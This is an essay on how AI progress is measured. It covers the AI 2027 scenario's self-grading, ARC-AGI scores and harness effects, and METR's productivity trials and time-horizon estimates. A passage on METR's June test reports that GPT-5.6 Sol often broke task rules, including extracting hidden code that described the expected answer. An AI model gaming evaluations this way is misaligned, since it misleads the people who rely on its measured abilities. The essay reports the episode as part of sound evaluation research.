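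*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario. It estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario and concludes that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted, but its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at a yearly rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

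If progress runs at a fraction $p$ of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario places at the start of 2027 will happen at

$$2025.25 + \frac{2027 - 2025.25}{p}.$$

With $p$ at 0.65, this gives the end of 2027. If the pace holds, then, even a scenario that ran well ahead of events in 2025 would be only about a year off. But its writers expected the pace to fall, because companies could not keep adding computing power and staff so quickly.

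The AI Futures Project got 65% by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it had also dropped the predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench score that had been far behind. The largest error was about public concern, which had not risen in the survey the group used. In the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group has seen no sign of that.

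These authors had an interest in the result because they were grading their own work and had a good record to protect, but they published their figures and admitted clear misses. In 2021 the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a blog post that predicted the next five years of AI largely correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another of the scenario's authors, lists its mistakes. The United States restricted chip exports to China and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, both about two years earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive.

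### Why a good forecast of scores can miss the effects

The respondents to the 2025 survey predicted test scores well, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Revenue grew faster than even these enthusiasts expected. That does not fit the common view, which Epoch AI quotes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that AI becomes impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

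Part of the revenue error came from an old figure. The survey gave the starting rate as $4.7 billion, but the rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew almost fivefold. Forecasts for 2026 may also be too low. Cotra forecast a combined revenue rate of $110 billion for December. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue rate had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If both reports are right, the total has already passed her forecast.

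A benchmark leaves out much of what determines whether people can use a system. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and little going on at once, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many simultaneous experiments. Correctly predicting the score of 1.13 was therefore not the same as predicting that AI could replace researchers. Similarly, in Cotra's wedding example, current systems can already do many of the steps, such as writing invitations and keeping a guest list, but one bad decision about the venue could spoil the event.

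Forecasters can also misjudge which effect will matter. The survey's median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI did raise it. Many had argued, apparently correctly, that models would not invent new kinds of weapon. But OpenAI's rules also allowed a high rating if a model gave enough help to people with only basic training, and respondents had thought that unlikely.

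Some forecasters now prefer to predict effects directly. The AI Futures Project bases its latest forecasts mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simplest model, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and when programmers work 20 times as fast, the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2 in August 2026. The model then reaches 20 after

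$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21$$

months, in the spring of 2028.

However, nobody has measured the present speed-up well. In a survey at Anthropic, employees' estimates averaged a factor of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 4, the same model gives the autumn of 2027, and starting from 1.2 it gives the spring of 2029. "AI 2027" had already assumed too large a speed-up for programmers in early 2025, as one of its authors explained in a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project. The team's estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of that year.

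## Tests built to show what AI cannot do

Some researchers test AI systems to show what they can't do. Their findings can be accurate and still go out of date quickly, as Dreyfus's evidence about chess programs did. A similar dispute began in 2020 over GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. That August, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested its common sense and argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that it had no idea what it was talking about. In one of their test stories, a host wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, the host saws the door in half.

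*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, by Marcus and Davis, reports the results of 157 tests. Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them because OpenAI had refused to give them access to GPT-3. Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They left out any prompt that the game answered sensibly and kept no record of those. The tests therefore show that GPT-3 made mistakes in commonsense reasoning, but not how often it made them on ordinary questions.

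### What a failure proves

The writer Gwern Branwen, who had experimented with GPT-3 at length, answered criticism of this kind with the rule that sampling, or drawing answers from the model, can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable word, so it gives the same answer every time. Summers-Stay ran nine of the tests only at temperature 0, and the other 148 both at 0 and at a setting that allowed some randomness.

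Suppose GPT-3 has a 40% chance of giving the right answer to a question and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. If it always chooses the more probable answer, it will be wrong every time. But if a tester draws ten answers at random, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%, so a program that can recognize the best answer will nearly always find it. According to *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion, this had happened with some of the errors critics were passing around.

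A success is therefore stronger evidence about what a model can do than a failure is. Unless it was luck, a success shows that the model can do the task with the prompts, settings and tools used. A failure is evidence only about that setup, and may be weak evidence even there. If the model's answers vary from run to run, a single failure is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 95%. Ten failures in a row lower that ceiling to 26%, and a hundred lower it to 3%, but someone might still find a prompt that works better.

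Taken to the extreme, Branwen's rule would make claims of ability impossible to refute, because a defender could always propose another prompt. Failures are stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when testers who want it to succeed have tried many configurations. Most users also need a model that is right nearly every time, so frequent failures matter to them even if the model sometimes succeeds.

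A better prompt can also cause new errors. People had noticed that GPT-3 answered nonsensical questions as if they made sense, and one user wrote a prompt that encouraged it to reply "Yo be real" to such questions. Davis tried a version that also allowed "I don't know". GPT-3 then sometimes rejected meaningful questions as nonsense, and answered "I don't know" to many quite easy ones.

### What a success proves

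A success can mislead too, if the model saw the question or something very similar during training. The blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about Donald Trump's tweets to which GPT-3 had given a series of absurd answers. Later it gave the same sensible reply every time, which raised the suspicion that OpenAI was fixing published failures one by one. But in January 2022 OpenAI had also switched its default to a version trained to follow instructions, which could have improved such answers generally. Once a prompt is public, nobody outside the company can easily tell which explanation is right.

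François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, had already designed a test to deal with this problem. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it gets. A test of intelligence in this sense has to use unfamiliar tasks, and it should require only what nearly everyone knows, such as how to count and that objects do not vanish.

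His test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that each puzzle gives two to six examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small puzzle invented for illustration, in which each number stands for a colour and 0 is the background:

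$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3&0\\2&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&3&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}5&0&0\\5&0&4\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\5&0&0\\5&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&6&0\\0&0&0\\1&6&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\;?$$

Most people soon see that the coloured squares fall and stack up, so in the answer the upper 6 lands on the lower one. Knowing this rule does not help with the next puzzle, where the rule may be to erase everything except the largest shape.

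ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, reports top scores only on puzzles it has not published. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. In the second edition, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of a test, it means that somebody solved each puzzle, not that a typical person solves them all.

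A model can learn the style of a test's puzzles even when the puzzles themselves are kept secret. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that a Google model had named the right colours while reasoning about a puzzle, although the test had given it only numbers. Its training data had evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

### Scores on the three editions

For years, results on ARC-AGI supported the sceptics. A program written specially for such puzzles won a 2020 contest despite solving only about 20% of the hidden ones. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced that OpenAI's o3 had reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize was already preparing a second edition in the same format. It had checked that the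 new puzzles were easy for people and expected them to be harder for AI. The table gives the best scores on hidden tasks. For the third edition, it includes only scores from ARC Prize's standard set-up.

| Edition | Launch | Early best score | Later best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024), 98.5% (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 3% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026), 95.8% (November 2026) |
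| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 30.2% (July 2026), 62.7% (September 2026), 81.2% (November 2026) |

The first edition of the ARC test no longer separates the leading systems. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list, shows ten entries between June and November 2026 with the same score, 98.5%.

Scores on the second edition depended heavily on the conditions. In December 2025, the winner of ARC Prize's own contest, which limits computing power, had solved 24% of the private puzzles at 20 cents each. In the same month, the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 a puzzle, using its own prompts and code with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports. A writer could have quoted the first figure to show that AI was weak at these puzzles or the second to show that it was strong.

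### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with simple games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the controls and the goal. In one game, one control turns a container and another pours paint, and the player must use both to copy a picture in the corner. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had learned what both controls did by its sixth step but never worked out how to use them together. In other games, models mistook the game for Tetris or Breakout and wasted their moves.

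The scoring is strict. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize had ten people play each game for the first time and used the second-best as the standard. If that person finished a level in $h$ actions and an AI takes $a$, the AI's score for the level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An AI that needs ten times as many actions as a human to complete a level scores 1% for that level. ARC Prize also planned to stop an AI after five times the human's number of actions, so any completed level would earn at least 4%. The best launch score was 0.37%, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.50% for a different model. With the planned cutoff, a score of 0.37% means that the model completed fewer than a tenth of the levels, when later levels are weighted more heavily, as they are in the scoring. The models were therefore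 failing to complete levels as well as using more actions than humans.

OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% by this measure. A player who finished every level would get that score by taking about 1.44 times as many actions as the second-best player. A model with 38% is therefore much closer to an ordinary person than a reader would think from its score alone.

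Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 1% until Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that the foundation had just changed its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and that it did not retest six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. Part of the small improvement may therefore have come from the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% on 9 July 2026. Fifteen days later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model.

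### One model, two scores

OpenAI was puzzled that its model Sol, which could solve open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the harness, the software ARC Prize used to run the model on the games. After every action, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

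OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the model summarizes a long record and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol now finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's list had got past the first.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score and chose the settings itself, but they were its ordinary settings for customers and contained nothing about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out software written to solve the benchmark but thought general settings were fair if testers reported them along with the cost.

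An earlier experiment with Duke University shows why he drew the line there. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness built by hand for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the skill in the known game had come from the people who wrote the harness.

ARC Prize therefore used two harnesses when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on hidden games for each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks.

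| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Under the Standard harness, it unexpectedly scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it put more of its thinking into the notes, which that harness keeps.

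Astra scored 62.7% using the same simple interface as other companies' models, and 99.9% using the memory features its maker designed for it. The higher score is the relevant one for judging whether any AI can learn these games, because one success is enough. It was also achieved under conditions closer to those of human players, who remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The lower score is better for ranking models or measuring progress since July.

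Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. The comparison exaggerated the improvement, but scores on the Standard harness still rose quickly, from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks.

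Scores still differ between harnesses. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Standard harness, at 81.2%.

### Do claims of inability just expire?

One reading of this history is that nobody should expect a claim that "AI can't do this" to last. ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 for just over five months if the adapter counts. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in *My Bet*, using absurd GPT-2 answers that Marcus had published. GPT-3 handled the same prompts well, and Alexander bet that such failures would keep disappearing as models got larger.

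Even the designers of ARC-AGI-3 underestimated how fast this would happen. They had expected that an AI able to finish the games would still need many more actions than a person, but with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester.

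People who rely on AI's limits for safety are most at risk if those limits disappear quickly. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI abilities often emerge faster than experts expect, so safety measures fall behind.

On the other reading, beating a test shows less than it seems to, because researchers keep finding new tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize holds a moderate version of this view. It called Astra a "step-function change" but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make such tasks any more.

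Marcus draws a stronger conclusion. In the essay on GPT-2 that Alexander quotes, he wrote that neural networks had much the same problems as they had nearly 25 years earlier, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. He treats each failure as a symptom of a missing ability, so in his view a model that passes the old examples may still lack it. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, he responds to Alexander's complaint that objectors just move on to new examples, and says that many of the criticisms were Davis's as well as his own.

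Some results support the view that these scores overstate general ability. Cognizant's researchers trained a model with 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, although nobody would call it generally intelligent, and scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Large models can also do well on one edition and badly on the next. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month, though the harness explains part of the gap.

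Claude Opus 5 allows a more direct check, because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning keeps private, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what Anthropic used. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is limited because it comes from a single private test.

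The weakness of Marcus's argument is that critics and test designers look for tasks that AI fails. As long as AI is worse than people at anything, someone who searches hard enough will find an example, just as someone who searches old newspapers will find foolish predictions. A new task that AI fails doesn't show whether such tasks are common or rare. Nor does it show that AI can't think, since people also fail many tasks that computers do easily.

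A record of discarded test ideas would help show whether AI is catching up with people. If designers once needed two attempts to find a task that people could do and AI could not, and now need two hundred, the gap is closing, even if AI scores near zero on every new test when it is published. Marcus and Davis did not keep a list of the prompts that AI Dungeon answered well in 2020.

Researchers could also write a large set of varied tasks, without checking them against any AI, and keep it secret for several years. During that time, they could run each new model on a fresh part of the set, using the same harness and the maker's usual settings. If scores on the secret tasks rose about as fast as scores on famous benchmarks, the ability would be general, but if they rose much more slowly, companies would mostly be training for the tests.

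ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether AI can create new ideas rather than apply known ones. A low first score would support Chollet's view only if ordinary people find the tasks easy, and they may not, because many people find it hard to come up with new ideas.

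## Two METR measurements that the technology outran

An employer deciding whether to use AI cares more about how much working time it saves than about how well it does at puzzles and games. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has timed programmers working with and without AI. It has also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, AI can complete by itself. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR has about 30 staff and relies mainly on private philanthropy, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. Both measurements were careful, but by early 2026 neither was precise for the newest AI.

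### A trial in which programmers misjudged AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve). The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. For every task, they predicted how long they would need with and without AI. The researchers then decided, usually by a simulated coin toss, whether the programmer could use AI. The work took place between February and June 2025, and most of the programmers used a code editor called Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

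Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers had expected to need 76 minutes with it, while economists and machine learning specialists whom the researchers consulted had expected about 61 or 62. After the trial, the programmers believed they had needed 80 minutes, but the real figure was 119.

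The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, but they were wrong about how AI would affect the time those tasks took. They could choose not to use AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. A programmer who could tell when it helped would have lost little time, so the slowdown reflects the programmers' misjudgement as well as the tools' faults.

Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues wrote that AI might still help people with unfamiliar code or small new projects, and that later models might speed up even these programmers.

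### The missing comparison group

In August 2025 the researchers began repeating the study with newer AI tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in total (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new ones | −4% | −15% to +9% |

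Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group clearly saved time. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the programmers who expected most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

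Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so the average saving is

$$\frac{8 \times 10\% + 2 \times 80\%}{10} = 24\%.$$

If the programmer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. Recruiting thousands more programmers who behave the same way would make that figure more precise, but no closer to 24%.

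Time had also become hard to record, because some programmers started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. If a programmer spends 30 minutes giving an agent instructions, does other work for an hour while it runs, and then spends 30 minutes checking the result, the task has taken one hour or two, depending on whether the wait counts. If the same task would have taken 100 minutes by hand, AI either saved 40% of the time or added 20%.

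The results probably understate the time saved, as METR concludes, but this is not certain. The programmers held back tasks based on how much time they expected AI to save, and in early 2025 programmers had expected AI to save time when it actually slowed them down. Some may also dislike working without AI because it makes the work easier, whether or not it saves time.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested the idea on the published data. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. This supports METR, although TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger. If half the tasks and programmers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the overall saving would be about 20% instead of 6%. TFD offered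 this estimate as a rough illustration, not a best guess.

METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks, which might bring back some of the people who refused. It could also ask each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more people would probably refuse.

Surveys avoid this problem, but they depend on the kind of judgement that failed in the 2025 trial. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR study of Anthropic, where staff had answered informal polls about how much faster AI made them. In October, some estimated a speedup as high as 12 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company.

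METR instead compared Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025. On the company's own index of test scores, its models improved 1.9 times as fast after that date as before, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. But METR had no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites two economists who think faster growth in spending and other resources explains much of the change. Outsiders can't settle the question because, before METR published its report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

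### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's other measurement tests people and AI systems separately, so no one has to give up AI. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took a person a second or so, and the longest about 30 hours. One task was to identify which of four files was a certain type of program. Another, which takes a person about eight hours, was to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

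The researchers timed skilled professionals attempting most of the tasks. A task's length is the average time of those who succeeded (the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of one very slow person). If nobody succeeded, a researcher estimated the length. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a failure.

METR fits a curve to these results. If $t$ is a task's length, the chance that the AI completes it is

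$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The number $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because $p$ is one half when $t$ equals $h$. The number $\beta$ describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit each system's passes and failures.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model. These figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.58, and the curve gives these chances of success.

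| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Opus 4.5 completes it |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

The model has a horizon of nearly five hours but fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, so it cannot do everything a person can do in five hours. The horizon also does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be only minutes.

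### Why the doubling times differ

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the test with 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The table compares doubling times on the two versions. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 320 minutes, the new estimate for Opus 4.5, to 167 hours, a month of full-time work.

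| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on 1.1 | Years to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 |

Most of the difference comes from the starting date. Horizons have grown faster in recent years, so a trend that begins in 2024 is steeper than one that includes the earlier, slower years. But the shorter trend is based on fewer models, so one unusual release can change it considerably.

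The choice of tasks explains the rest. On the new version, estimates for two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower values at the start and higher ones at the end make the line steeper, though none of these models had changed. The new version does not change the longest trend, partly because METR reused its old results for the oldest models.

### Running out of long tasks

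To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. No task took more than 30 hours. Weeks after releasing the new version, METR (2026) called it "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February.

That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

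With so few failures on long tasks, the estimate depended heavily on how METR drew the curve. In March METR (2026) explained that it had just corrected a mistake that biased $\beta$ towards small values and so made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and for strong models that point lies near or beyond the longest tasks. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

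Other reasonable choices also had large effects on Opus 4.6's measured horizon. It fell to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR left out the tasks it had made public, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of them. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. The horizon also fell, from 12 hours to 9, if METR counted Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though this improved the model's record. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so removing them made the curve steeper and moved the 50% point to a shorter task length.

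The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest guesses are probably too high on average, since a task is more likely to be ranked among the longest if someone has overestimated it. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

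In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

| Rule-breaking attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
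| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR usually counts these attempts as failures, which assumes that Sol could not have solved the tasks honestly, and nobody knows whether it could. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based that conclusion on scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend. Anyone who uses the trend to interpret a measurement can't also use that measurement to check whether the trend is continuing.

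METR presented its next results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. Both news reports say METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but Kwa and colleagues had found seven months.

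The new figures fit the earlier ones fairly well. A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow from 12 hours in early February to 40 hours in mid-August, and OpenAI released Astra in early September. The agreement is only rough, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and they did much worse. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

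### Is succeeding half the time enough?

In May METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which alarmed many people online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that unreliability has always been the main weakness of such systems. He thought METR's existing tasks would still be hard enough if it required 80% or 95% success.

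Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5, the gap was elevenfold. Part of that gap may come from the shape of METR's curve. METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, the gap would shrink to about 3.5-fold. In the original data, 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate as 50% horizons, doubling every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure 95% horizons reliably.

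People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) on the two sets that contained the longer tasks, although some may have given up on tasks they could have finished.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a programmer five hours, an AI agent gets it right half the time, and checking the agent's work takes an hour. Trying the agent first takes an average of $1 + 0.5 \times 5 = 3.5$ hours, which saves 30%. If checking takes three hours, the average is 5.5 hours, and the programmer would be faster working alone.

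METR has since proposed a measure that takes cost into account. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work. The six models it tested had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. The $2,500 figure is very uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on estimates by an AI model.

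### Tidy tasks and real work

Critics also object to the tasks themselves. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them automatically, that none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and that few punish mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged most of the ways the tasks differ from real work. They rated many of the tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working, and found that, among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones. But its results had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

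METR measures time horizons by how long tasks take human testers, so if the testers were slow, every horizon is too long. On some tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. Slow testers would not affect the horizon's doubling time if they were equally slow on short and long tasks.

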